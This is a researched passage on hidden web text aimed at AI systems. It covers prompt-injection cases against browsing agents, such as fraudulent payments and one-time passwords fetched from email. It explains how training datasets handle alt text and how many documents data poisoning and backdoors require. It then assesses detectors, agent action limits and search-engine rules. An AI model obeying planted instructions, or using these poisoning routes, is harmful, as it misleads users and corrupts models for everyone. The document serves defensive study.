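Some retellings reported attempted attacks as successful. Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants* presents the Forcepoint cases as attacks that exploit assistants such as GitHub Copilot, but Sewani wrote only that such tools could come across the text. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, reports that the two Zscaler campaigns caused financial losses and calls the harm "realized,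 not just potential". The page labels the text as written by software and warns readers not to report it as the OECD's official view. Zscaler never reported a theft, but anyone counting incidents from such a database would record one.

Zscaler checked the scammer's wallet and found payments, but they were larger than the fake library's price, and the company suspects they came from earlier scams. This is fairly good evidence that few or no agents had paid in cryptocurrency by early July. It doesn't cover card payments, which only Stripe and the scammer can see, or payments made on the nine other sites.

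A successful version of this scam would also have no reported victims for a while. The developer would see a $3 charge for a software licence and a key that looked real, and the agent's summary might describe the purchase as the fix for the error.

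## What training datasets keep of alt text and hidden text

The fake library and the fake DeBank depended on an agent reading the page during a task. Hidden text can also reach a model earlier, through its training datasets. People who build datasets for language models mostly discard alt text, metadata and code, while the builders of the largest public datasets for image models collected alt text to use as captions.

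### A command read once and a pattern learned in training

When an assistant opens the kettle page, it receives the hidden line in the middle of a job, and the danger is that it takes the line for an order. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model has no job beyond predicting text. A program feeds it passages and adjusts its internal numbers so that it predicts each next token a little better. For a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the program tries to lower

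−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A planted line telling AI systems to recommend the kettle is just one more sentence to predict at this stage. Training makes the model slightly better at producing such lines but gives it no particular reason to obey them.

A writer who wants to change the model's behaviour has to supply examples of the new behaviour, such as many pages in which a question about kettles is followed by praise for one brand. This is called *data poisoning*. If the model shows the behaviour only when its input contains a certain phrase or image, the poisoning has created a *backdoor*, and the phrase or image is its *trigger*.

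Most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues counted are commands, so they are badly suited to influencing a model through training. Planted claims are better suited, because a page that calls a kettle the safest on the market is already an example of what its writer wants the model to write.

An assistant that obeys a hidden line usually does so in only one conversation, but a pattern learned in training stays in the model for all its users until the company trains it away or replaces the model.

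### From the raw archive to plain text

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic crawl the web themselves and rarely publish how they process the pages, so public datasets are the best available guide. The best documented is FineWeb, a collection of English web text from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets* how they reduced 96 Common Crawl snapshots to 15 trillion tokens. The dataset has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to its Hugging Face page, *FineWeb*.

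Common Crawl publishes each snapshot in two forms. The WARC files hold the raw data, including the full HTML of every page, and the WET files hold a ready-made plain-text version. *DataComp-LM* (2024) notes that several older datasets, including C4, RedPajama and the first version of Dolma, start from the WET files.

Penedo and colleagues found that the ready-made text contained too many menus and too much standard wording, so they extracted the text again from the raw files. They used trafilatura, an open-source library that tries to keep only a page's main article. To check this choice, they trained small models on 28 billion tokens each, differing only in the extraction method. The model trained on trafilatura's text clearly did better.

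*DataComp-LM* confirms the result with a second tool, resiliparse. Both tools raised the project's combined benchmark score by at least 2.5 points over the ready-made text. Models trained on text from the two tools were of similar quality, but resiliparse ran eight times faster, so the project adopted it.

Newer collections reuse the same extracted text. *FineWeb2* (2025) draws on almost 100 snapshots and takes the roughly 60% of documents that were not counted as English. *GneissWeb* (2025) starts from the finished FineWeb, so it also lacks any text that trafilatura removed.

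All these teams chose their extraction method to get better models, so any protection against hidden text is a by-product. A developer who found that looser extraction gave better scores would have a good reason to drop the stricter method.

### What survives extraction

By default, Trafilatura outputs plain text without metadata, according to its *Python usage* documentation. The library includes images only if the programmer turns them on, and then it records each image's alt text, address and title. It also omits link addresses unless the programmer asks for them. The current source code has the same defaults.

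Hugging Face reports using precision mode in the comparison that led it to choose the library. This mode risks extracting too little text to avoid extracting the wrong text. Hugging Face mentions no other setting, so image extraction was presumably off.

| Channel | In text extracted by trafilatura | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | Absent | The extractor works on the HTML |
| Page metadata | Absent by default | Documentation and code |
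| JSON-LD | Absent in precision mode; otherwise possible on pages with little text | Documentation and code |
| Comments in the code | Absent | No setting adds them |
| Alt text and image file names | Absent by default | Documentation and code |
| Text whose own tag marks it as hidden | Probably absent | Description of a copy of the library |
| Text hidden by colour, size or position | Possibly present | Inference |
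| Readers' comments below an article | Present by default; precision mode removes more of them | Documentation |

The row for JSON-LD needs a qualification because trafilatura has a fallback for pages where it finds little text. The fallback looks for paragraphs, JSON metadata, or both. An older version of the code includes a search pattern for the structured-data field where news sites repeat the body of an article. The current code skips the fallback in precision mode. A developer using the ordinary settings could therefore collect a whole article from structured data that no visitor had seen, but probably not a false customer rating, which is in a different field.

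The evidence about styling is weaker. Docs.rs' *trafilatura 0.3.0* documents other developers' port of the library to another programming language, which removes hidden elements before choosing the text. The port presumably follows the original, but the version used for FineWeb may have behaved differently.

Removing hidden elements would also catch only some of the hiding methods. Trafilatura processes a page's code without displaying the page, so it can recognise a hidden passage only from the passage's own tags. It can't detect white text on a white background when a separate stylesheet sets the colour. Low contrast was the most common hiding method in the web count, so an extractor would treat many hidden passages as ordinary text.

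Whether a hidden line reaches the dataset would then depend on its place on the page. NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html extractors.trafilatura*, documentation for a data-preparation tool that uses the trafilatura library, explains that trafilatura first excludes unwanted parts such as navigation bars, then judges the remaining elements by type, text length and number of links. A hidden line in the footer would normally be removed with the footer, while one between two paragraphs of the article would probably stay. NVIDIA's tool also passes extra settings on to trafilatura, so a developer could include alt text in the dataset by changing one setting.

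Penedo and colleagues judged the extraction by reading samples and testing the trained models, and neither method would be likely to reveal a stray hidden sentence. Khodayari and colleagues have the affected pages, and running them through trafilatura and resiliparse would show directly how many of the instructions remain in the extracted text. This test would need no new crawl and no language model.

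Some builders also remove web addresses. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), whose filters FineWeb partly reuses, describes deleting all of them from the extracted text. Words placed in an address would be lost from that dataset even if the page displayed the address in full.

### Quality filters and duplicates

After extraction, Penedo and colleagues discarded pages on a blocklist of adult sites and pages that a language classifier scored below 0.65 for English. They then applied rules about length, common words and repetition, which left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates cut that to 20 trillion, and further quality rules cut it to the final 15 trillion.

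These rules mostly accept or reject whole pages, so a hidden sentence in an otherwise decent article usually survives. None of them checks for text addressed to an AI system. One might still remove some by accident, because it rejects any page whose extracted text contains a curly bracket. JSON-LD is full of curly brackets, so if a block of it leaked into the extracted text, the rule would reject the whole page. In a test on one snapshot, this rule removed 2.8% of the tokens.

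FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face's stricter version of FineWeb, keeps only the 1.3 trillion tokens that a classifier rated as highly educational, about 9% of the original, so a shop's product pages would rarely qualify.

The removal of duplicates matters more to anyone who plants the same text many times. The program breaks each page into overlapping sequences of five words and computes a compact fingerprint of 112 numbers from them, arranged in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. If *s* is the number of sequences that the pages share, divided by the number that occur in either, the chance of a match is

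P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

That gives about 5% for *s* = 0.5, 77% for *s* = 0.75 and more than 99.9% for *s* = 0.9. If the kettle shop published a hundred nearly identical pages, one would usually remain.

Copying a single line onto many different pages has no such consequence. Take two pages of 500 words that share only a hidden line of 20 words. Each page contains 496 five-word sequences, and the line accounts for 16 of them, so

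s = 16 ÷ (496 + 496 − 16) ≈ 0.016

and the chance of a match is practically zero. The most copied template in the web count would therefore survive this step wherever the pages differed and the text had come through extraction.

Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates within each snapshot but not across all 96. They had first tried removing them across the whole collection, but only 4 trillion tokens remained, the resulting models barely improved, and the text left over from an old snapshot was worse than the text removed from it. A page captured in 12 Common Crawl snapshots may therefore contribute 12 copies to the dataset. About two-thirds of the pages with planted instructions already had them a year before the count, so the same instructions could enter the dataset more than once.

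### Two hundred and fifty documents

For years, researchers described poisoning as a percentage of the training data. An earlier experiment had poisoned 0.1% of a language model's pretraining data, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. If an attacker has to poison a fixed percentage, the attack would get harder as datasets grow.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They also used smaller and larger datasets for some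 runs and trained each set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

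Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in a less crude attack. They resumed the training of Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. When they poisoned the later training stage that turns a model into an assistant, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

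Anyone with a website can publish 250 pages, so the result makes poisoning look much more practical than the old percentages did. But Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, so the poison never had to be crawled from a web page or get through text extraction or a quality filter. They also didn't test any hidden channel. They state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack, partly because they did not check whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that follows pretraining. Their largest model is also small by current standards.

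The missing steps can be put into a formula. If a crawler collects a share *c* of the attacker's pages, the planted text survives extraction on a share *e* of those, and a share *f* of the remainder passes the filters and the removal of duplicates, then

pages needed ≈ 250 ÷ (c × e × f)

With invented values of *c* = 0.5, *e* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.5, the attacker would need 1,250 pages. For hidden text, the result depends mainly on *e*, which should be close to zero for alt text, metadata, headers and code comments in a FineWeb-style dataset. If *e* is zero, no number of pages is enough. Pale text inside an article is the only kind of hidden text with a plausible route into the dataset.

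The value of *f* may also be low for this poison, because developers use quality filters partly to remove gibberish. A page made up mostly of random tokens could easily fail the language test.

An attacker may have no reason to hide the text. Somebody who owns 1,250 unvisited pages can write the poison as ordinary visible text, which survives extraction better. Hiding it helps only on pages with human visitors, such as those of a popular site that the attacker has broken into.

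*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker could poison training data through a popular site without hiding any text. Wikipedia publishes copies of its contents on a known schedule, and datasets draw on those copies. An attacker can edit articles just before they are copied, so that volunteers undo the vandalism too late. Souly and colleagues cite the resulting estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of the Dolma dataset. That is roughly 1,700 times the share that 250 documents had in the 13-billion-parameter experiment. Copying articles in random order, or waiting until moderators have reviewed recent edits, would make such timing much harder.

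### Alt text as a caption

Image models need pictures paired with descriptions, and alt text is the web's largest ready-made source of such pairs. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, searched Common Crawl's records for images with alt text and in 2022 released LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion picture addresses with their captions. From the kettle page, such a dataset would keep only the photo's address and the words "Blue enamel kettle with a wooden handle", while FineWeb does the reverse.

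LAION started with about 50 billion candidates and applied simple filters.

| Filter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Length | Drop pairs whose alt text has fewer than five characters |
| Image size | Drop pictures smaller than five kilobytes |
| Language | Sort captions into English, other languages and undetermined |
| Image-text similarity | Drop pairs that score below 0.28 for English captions or 0.26 for the rest |

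The last filter did most of the work. It used CLIP, a model from OpenAI that turns a picture and a caption into lists of numbers, *u* and *v*, and compares them in the same way as the sentence similarity score described earlier:

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Alt text that contains only a camera's file name or "click here" should score badly when paired with a photo of a kettle. So should a command to AI systems, because it describes nothing in the picture. But the filter doesn't check whether the text is true, so "The safest kettle on the market" would probably pass because it mentions a kettle.

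### Poisoned pairs from 2021 to 2023

CLIP is trained by *contrastive learning*, which adjusts the model until matching pictures and captions get similar lists of numbers and mismatched ones do not. The model learns to match each picture with its caption, so planted alt text can directly teach it a false association, without the model having to follow any instruction.

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) shows how few false image-caption pairs an attacker needs to manipulate a model. To make the model misjudge one chosen picture, the attacker adds copies of it to the training data with wrong captions, such as calling a particular kettle a toaster. To create a backdoor, the attacker puts the same small patch on many different pictures and gives them all captions for one object. The model then tends to identify any picture with the patch as that object.

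| Study | What the attacker controls | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | Captions and pictures | 3 pairs in 3 million for one chosen picture; 300 in 3 million for a backdoor |
| Carlini and colleagues | Pictures at addresses already in the dataset | 0.01% of LAION-400M for about $60, at 2022 prices |
| *Nightshade* (2023) | Pictures with accurate captions | Fewer than 100 for one subject |

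Carlini and Terzis inserted their image-text pairs into a finished dataset, as Souly and colleagues later did with text. The similarity filter would probably reject a photo of a kettle labelled as a toaster if it were collected from the web.

The picture attack by Carlini and colleagues avoids that filter. LAION distributes addresses and captions but not the pictures, so everyone who uses the dataset has to download the pictures themselves, perhaps years later. In the meantime, some of the domain names expire. An attacker who buys one can put different pictures at the old addresses, and the dataset will pair them with captions that LAION has already checked. The attacker doesn't change the alt text, which the site's original owner wrote in good faith.

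The quoted price would cover 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 pictures, the same share as in the backdoor experiment. Carlini and colleagues examined 10 datasets and knew of no real attack of this kind. They proposed that datasets include a checksum, a short code computed from each picture, so that download tools can reject any picture that has changed. They supplied patches for the most popular download tool. The check also rejects pictures that a site has only resized.

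Developers at the University of Chicago made *Nightshade* to help artists and other content owners push AI companies towards paying for licences. The tool changes a picture in ways that a person barely notices but that teach an image generator the wrong thing about its subject. It works with few pictures because even a dataset of billions contains relatively few examples of most subjects. The alt text can be accurate, so checking for false captions would not find the altered pictures.

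### Captions written by machines

The biggest change since those experiments has been in the captions. Alt text is often short, vague or wrong, and developers found that image generators follow requests better when trained on descriptions written by another model. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had trained DALL·E 3 with 95% machine-written captions. In 2024, Stability AI used equal parts original and machine-written captions for Stable Diffusion 3.

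Replacing alt text with a machine-written caption removes the site owner's words. If a developer keeps the original text for 5% of the pictures, an attacker has to plant 20 times as many false captions for the same number to remain, such as 6,000 instead of 300. Machine captions offer less protection against altered pictures, because the captioning model works from the picture. It may describe a swapped photo accurately, in which case the photo teaches the model being trained little that is false. Words printed inside the picture can still end up in the caption.

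In 2025, researchers presented LightShed, a program that detects pictures altered with tools such as *Nightshade* and largely reverses the changes.

*Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports that Carlini and Terzis needed to poison less than 0.1% of the training data. It also describes later attacks that search for more effective triggers or poison models that several parties train together. It argues that checking labels is not enough and that defenders should examine how a model represents images internally. These laboratory results provide little evidence about whether alt text on a real page would get into a current dataset and affect a model trained on it.

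The number of false image-text pairs needed to attack a modern image model also remains uncertain. LAION-5B is about 2,000 times as large as the dataset that Carlini and Terzis poisoned. If success depends on the share of false pairs, their backdoor would need some 585,000 of them at that scale. If it depends on the absolute number, as Souly and colleagues found for text, 300 might still be enough.

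## Filters, detectors and search-engine rules

The text extractor used to build FineWeb was chosen to get better models, and it removes most hidden text as a side effect. Assistants that open live pages often drop hidden text unintentionally too. Developers who want to handle it deliberately can remove text, label it, scan it for attacks, or restrict what an agent does after reading it.

| Method | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
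|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping parts of the page during conversion | Headers, comments, most metadata, usually JSON-LD | Text hidden by styling, visible text | Facts that exist only in the dropped parts |
| Keeping only what a browser displays | Most text hidden by colour, size or position as well | Visible commands and claims | Running a browser, losing alt text and closed panels |
| Labelling text with its source | Some commands, depending on the model | False claims | A slightly longer input, some false alarms |
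| Classifiers | Most familiar commands | New wording, false claims | False alarms, delay, blocked pages |
| Limiting the agent's actions | Payments, deletions and leaks outside the task | False answers | More confirmations, less independence |

### Dropping parts of the page

About 70% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in headers, comments, structured data and metadata, which a typical converter leaves out. Developers added this conversion step to shorten pages, but it also removes most of the known planted commands with almost no extra work.

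The user loses information when one of those places holds something useful. If a script loads the kettle shop's visible price and the only other copy is in JSON-LD, the assistant finds no price.

Conversion keeps a sentence hidden by a separate stylesheet but removes the evidence that it was hidden. The protection is also fragile because nobody maintains it as a defence. A developer who starts keeping image descriptions or JSON-LD to get better answers may let planted text back in without noticing. Running a test page with a marker in every channel through the converter after each change would reveal this.

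### Keeping only what a browser displays

A stricter filter loads the page in a browser, runs its scripts, and checks the size, colour and position of each passage before passing it on. It would remove most of the 2,703 hidden passages that Khodayari and colleagues found in page elements.

A strict rule would also remove legitimate text, because the researchers' contrast and position tests can flag passages that visitors can read. A looser rule would keep those passages but let through more planted text. Either rule would remove the kettle shop's delivery terms because they are in a closed panel.

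Running a browser for every page is also slower than stripping tags, and a display filter has no effect on visible commands, which were the most common kind in Unit 42's collection.

### Two rules for one alt text

Removing hidden text can't fully solve the problem. A filter that removes everything invisible would delete a kettle's alt text, "Blue enamel kettle with a wooden handle", and an AI assistant might then be unable to tell a blind customer that the handle is wooden. But if the filter keeps alt text, a marketplace seller can use that field to tell AI systems to recommend his kettle or to call it the safest on the market.

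Several compromises are possible, and each one fails somewhere.

A strict length limit could catch long hidden text, because honest alt text is usually short, but it would miss short insertions and cut off an accurate description of a complicated chart. The kettle's description has 39 characters, the file name that redirected GitHub Copilot Chat had 149, and the claim about the safest kettle needs only 27.

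Comparing the text with the picture, as LAION did when it filtered captions, should catch most commands but would probably let the claim through.

A machine-written caption would replace the seller's words, but it would also lose facts that a photo doesn't show, such as the kettle's capacity.

The shop can do better by having its own chatbot keep the staff's alt text and ignore the sellers', since it knows who wrote each description. An outside assistant usually can't do this because the page's code rarely records who wrote each field.

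Keeping alt text seems the better choice for an assistant that only answers questions. Khodayari and colleagues found one instruction in an image element among 15,387 cases, while web standards call for a description on almost every image, so removing all alt text would discard many legitimate descriptions to block very few instructions. The assistant should treat the text as an unverified description from the page and attribute any claim to the seller. An agent that can spend money needs further protection, but requiring confirmation before payment would protect users more than removing alt text.

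### Labelling text with its source

Labels leave the text in place and identify its source for the model. In tests by Koide and colleagues, measures of this kind nearly eliminated successful attacks on GPT-5, but Llama 4 still failed more than half the time, so how well a label works depends on the model.

Developers can also train models to treat instructions and data differently. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes StruQ, which sends instructions and data to the model through two separate channels, and Meta SecAlign, which trains a model on examples of planted instructions.

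Labels are easy to add, but most identify the site, not the person who wrote the text. One page of the kettle shop may contain text by the owner, several sellers and dozens of customers. Search Engine Journal reports a related warning from Microsoft about companies that asked assistants to remember them as trusted sources. Many of their sites had comment sections or forums, and an assistant that trusts a site may also trust strangers' comments on it.

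A correct label also doesn't stop a model from accepting a false claim. Gemini identified the test page as the source of the battery complaint about the earbuds but still presented the complaint as fact.

### BrowseSafe and its test pages

A classifier reads the page before the agent does and decides whether it contains an attack. Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, shows why an agent maker would want one. According to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), the security team at Brave, a rival browser company, hid instructions where users would not see them, such as in white text and HTML comments. When asked only to summarise the page, Comet carried out actions on other sites, including fetching one-time passwords from email.

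Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work at Perplexity, built BrowseSafe, which uses a classifier to detect malicious instructions in content that an AI agent retrieves. Each tool that can return web pages, emails, calendar events or uploaded files carries a flag. When a flagged tool returns something, the classifier scans it while the agent plans its next step. The classifier reads the raw content because planted text may already have influenced a model that summarized it. If the classifier raises an alarm, the software replaces the content with a notice that leaves out the malicious wording, so that the agent doesn't obey the text while explaining the danger.

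To train and test the classifier, the researchers took text from real websites, removed personal details, wrapped it in generated HTML and planted an attack in about half of the pages. They also added harmless lookalikes to both halves, such as comments, hidden form fields and hidden text for accessibility. Without them, a classifier could learn to treat any hidden element as an attack. The set has 14,719 pages, including 3,680 for testing.

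Two measures describe the results. *Recall* is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard-2, 86 million parameters | 22.1% | 98.3% | 0.360 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 66.4% | 99.4% | 0.796 |
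| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 79.2% | 93.0% | 0.855 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longest reasoning | 80.1% | 93.5% | 0.863 |
| BrowseSafe | 84.1% | 97.8% | 0.904 |

BrowseSafe also answered in under a second, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds. Sonnet refused to classify 669 of the test pages in the setting shown, and the researchers counted each refusal as an alarm.

BrowseSafe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on pages made by the same process as the test pages. When the researchers left certain hiding places out of the training data and tested on those, its F1 fell to 0.788, below GPT-5's score on the ordinary test. Testing on new websites caused no such drop. Such a detector therefore depends heavily on having seen the hiding place before, which is a serious weakness against people who keep finding new places to put text.

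Averaged over all the models tested, detection was better for attacks in hidden places, such as comments and data attributes, than for attacks rewritten to blend into visible text. A display filter therefore mostly removes attacks that a classifier would have found anyway, and leaves the harder ones. Honest hidden text that resembles an attack also makes detection harder if it is left in place. Average accuracy fell from 90.2% on pages with none of these lookalikes to 81.2% on pages with three.

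Long pages add a further difficulty. BrowseSafe cuts them into chunks and raises an alarm if any chunk looks malicious. If each harmless chunk had the same probability *p* of a false alarm, independently of the others, a page of *n* chunks would trigger one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With invented values of *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 30, that is about 3%. The rule protects against an attack buried deep in a page, but it penalises longer pages.

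### The 2026 detectors

Chen and colleagues trained two much smaller detectors, one for text and one for screenshots, on their newer collection, BrowseSafe++. They paired each attacked page with an otherwise identical copy without the attack, so that the detectors couldn't use differences in topic or layout as clues.

The *false-positive rate* is the share of clean pages that a detector flags. The table gives results for text detection.

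| Detector | F1, HTML | False positives, HTML | F1, Markdown | False positives, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard (the new text detector) | 98.3 | 1.4% | 93.3 | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 | 14.3% | 91.3 | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 | 21.0% | 89.0 | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 | 4.0% | 84.9 | 3.8% |

BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with roughly $19 to $181 for the large commercial models. It works better on HTML than on Markdown, although both versions contain the whole attack. Developers should therefore scan a page before converting it, but the scan may then block the page because of a comment that the converter would have deleted.

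The test attacks were also easier to find than attacks in general. The researchers started from pages that a classifier or a list of telltale phrases had flagged, and kept a page only if at least four of six votes by three commercial models identified an attack. The test therefore excludes any attack that all of these systems miss. GPT-5.5 was one of the three voting models, which may also inflate its own result.

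Chen and colleagues also placed BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and repeated the rewriting test described earlier. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages containing the original attacks but did much worse against the rewritten ones.

| Attempts allowed | Success without the detector | Success with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 78.9% | 60.4% |
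| 64 | 93.6% | 84.2% |

The detector slows a persistent attacker but doesn't stop one. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent finished on clean pages from 97.9% to 91.2%.

Blocking a page can help the attacker. In 14 of the 862 successful attacks, the agent never saw the page, and some of these attacks were meant only to disrupt the task. Someone who wanted to keep assistants away from the kettle shop might only need to post a customer review that sets off the detector.

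An agent that can recognize an attack may still follow it, so it may not be a reliable substitute for a detector. In 74% of the cases where a model followed planted text, the same model had identified the attack in a separate test.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Half the pages in these tests contain an attack, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found instructions on about 8 pages per million. BrowseSafe-Guard's published figures for HTML imply a recall of about 98%. On a million pages drawn at random from the crawl, it would raise about

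8 × 0.98 ≈ 8 correct alarms, and 999,992 × 0.0135 ≈ 13,500 false ones

so only about one alarm in 1,700 would be real. If attacks were a hundred times as common as the count suggests, it would still be only about one in 18.

The false-positive rate on ordinary pages may be lower than in the test, because the test's clean pages were copies of pages that had carried an attack or looked suspicious. But even at a tenth of the test rate, false alarms would far outnumber correct ones during ordinary browsing.

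An alarm is therefore a better reason to handle a page carefully than to discard it. The software could keep the page but require the user's approval for anything beyond an answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar for borderline cases, where an uncertain scan result would tighten a second check on the agent's tool calls.

### What an AUC of 0.998 measures

A detector usually produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. The AUC, or area under the curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of clean items flagged, and the area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean item:

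AUC = (pairs in which the attack scores higher + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and five clean pages score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The first attack scores higher than all five clean pages and the second scores higher than three, so the attack scores higher in 8 of the 10 pairs and the AUC is 0.8. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

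In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li and colleagues examined *hidden-state probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers while it works. Such a probe might detect an attack before the model starts its reply. The researchers replayed 80 recorded web tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available model that reads text and images, and planted one attack in each task. They trained the probe on 48 tasks and tested it on 20. For attacks shown as a banner on the screenshot, the probe's AUC was 0.998.

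They then changed the words in the banner and kept its position, colour and font.

| Banner | AUC against clean steps | AUC of the real attack against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 0.998 | |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured box without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe scored meaningless characters as highly as an attack, so it had apparently learned to detect the presence of a banner with writing. It may also have picked up part of the meaning, because the real attack usually scored higher than the harmless instructions. The 0.489 figure is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.33 to 0.65, because there were only 20 test tasks.

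The probe detected text planted in the accessibility tree with an AUC of only 0.705. To catch 95% of those attacks, it would have had to flag 75% of the clean steps. In 70% of the test tasks, it also scored harmless inserted text of roughly the same length higher than the attack.

For these text attacks, the four simple measurements mentioned earlier reached a perfect AUC of 1.000, although none of them depends on what the text says. One was the number of tokens added to the clean version of the input, which separates the two groups by construction because it is zero for every clean step and positive for every attacked one. A working browser has no clean version to compare with, so the result provides no usable detector. But it shows that a high score on such a test is not evidence that a detector understands instructions.

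Paired pages like those of Chen and colleagues remove many, but not all, such shortcuts, because the attacked copy still has a passage that the clean one lacks. Replacing the attack with harmless text of the same length, as Li and colleagues did with the banner, would make the test harder and more informative.

Even with a true AUC of 0.998, most of the probe's alarms would be false where attacks are rare. At the threshold that caught 95% of the banner attacks, the probe flagged 0.5% of clean steps. At those rates, a million random pages would produce about 8 correct alarms and 5,000 false ones. Li and colleagues tested one main model on one set of tasks, and they present their broader conclusion as a conjecture.

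### Limiting what the agent may do

*Building Browser Agents* argues that detection makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not eliminate any type of attack, and that even a tiny failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or a bank account. The alternative is to assume that some planted text will fool the model and to ensure that the model can do little damage when that happens.

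Information-flow control, which Zhang and colleagues list among the existing approaches, does this by tracking where data comes from. Suppose the user asks an agent to buy the cheapest of three kettles. The software marks everything from the three shops as untrusted, along with any step that depends on it. Ordinary program code, whose rules the text can't change, then blocks certain marked actions or asks the user first. The agent can compare the prices, but it can't pay a new recipient or send the user's address elsewhere without approval.

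The method needs no list of suspicious phrases, so it works equally well against a command in alt text, a header or a channel that nobody has thought of yet. However, it makes the agent less independent. Nearly every useful task involves reading a page and then acting, so strict rules produce many requests for approval, and users who see too many stop reading them.

Limiting an agent's actions also doesn't protect its answers. Of the 862 attacks that succeeded against the agent protected by BrowseSafe-Guard, only 194 (23%) aimed to change something such as a file or a message. Even a perfect limit on actions would not have stopped most of the others. Those 194 could have harmed the user most, though, and in 182 of them the agent also completed the user's own task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

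### What companies say about fetched pages

Microsoft (2025) lists these defences for assistants that read outside text, such as Copilot: detection tools, user consent and fixed rules that block known ways of sending data out.

OpenAI and Anthropic described similar combinations in 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. For GPT-5, OpenAI said it trained the model to ignore instructions in web pages and tool results, and prevented live connections after tool calls to limit leaks. Anthropic described training, detection and response for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's web fetch tool opens only addresses already in the conversation, which makes it harder for an attacker to send out data by having the model invent an address.

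These measures are meant to control what happens once hidden text reaches the model. An assistant may read text that its users can't see.

### Rules for site owners at Google and Bing

Google's long-standing spam policy prohibits sites from using text that visitors can't easily see solely to manipulate search engines, such as white text on a white background or text positioned off the screen. Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google uses both automated systems and human reviewers to find these sites.

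The policy exempts panels that open on a click and text that helps screen reader users. Google therefore judges alt text by its purpose, which a person can assess more easily than a converter can.

In the original wording of its rule on prompt injection, Bing told site owners not to add content that attempts it "on language models used by Bing". The penalty was "demotion or even delisting" from the search results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024) reproduces the wording.

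Microsoft rewrote the Bing Webmaster Guidelines in February 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* (2026) reports that the introduction now covers Copilot and the results that Bing supplies to other AI systems. According to Search Engine Journal, a brief mention of prompt injection became a full section titled "Prompt Injection and AI Manipulation", about attempts to interfere with the models that Bing or Copilot uses. The section on keyword stuffing now also covers text engineered to trigger citations or AI responses. That description would fit the 542 instructions in the web count that asked models to cite the page. Search Engine Journal doesn't mention whether the penalty changed.

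The 2024 wording covered failed attempts as well as successful ones and made no exception for self-defence. An owner who hides a line in a page to confuse scrapers could therefore lose visitors from Bing. Under the rewritten guidelines, owners can restrict Copilot more safely with the NOARCHIVE tag, which keeps a page out of its answers, or NOCACHE, which limits it to the page's address, title and snippet.

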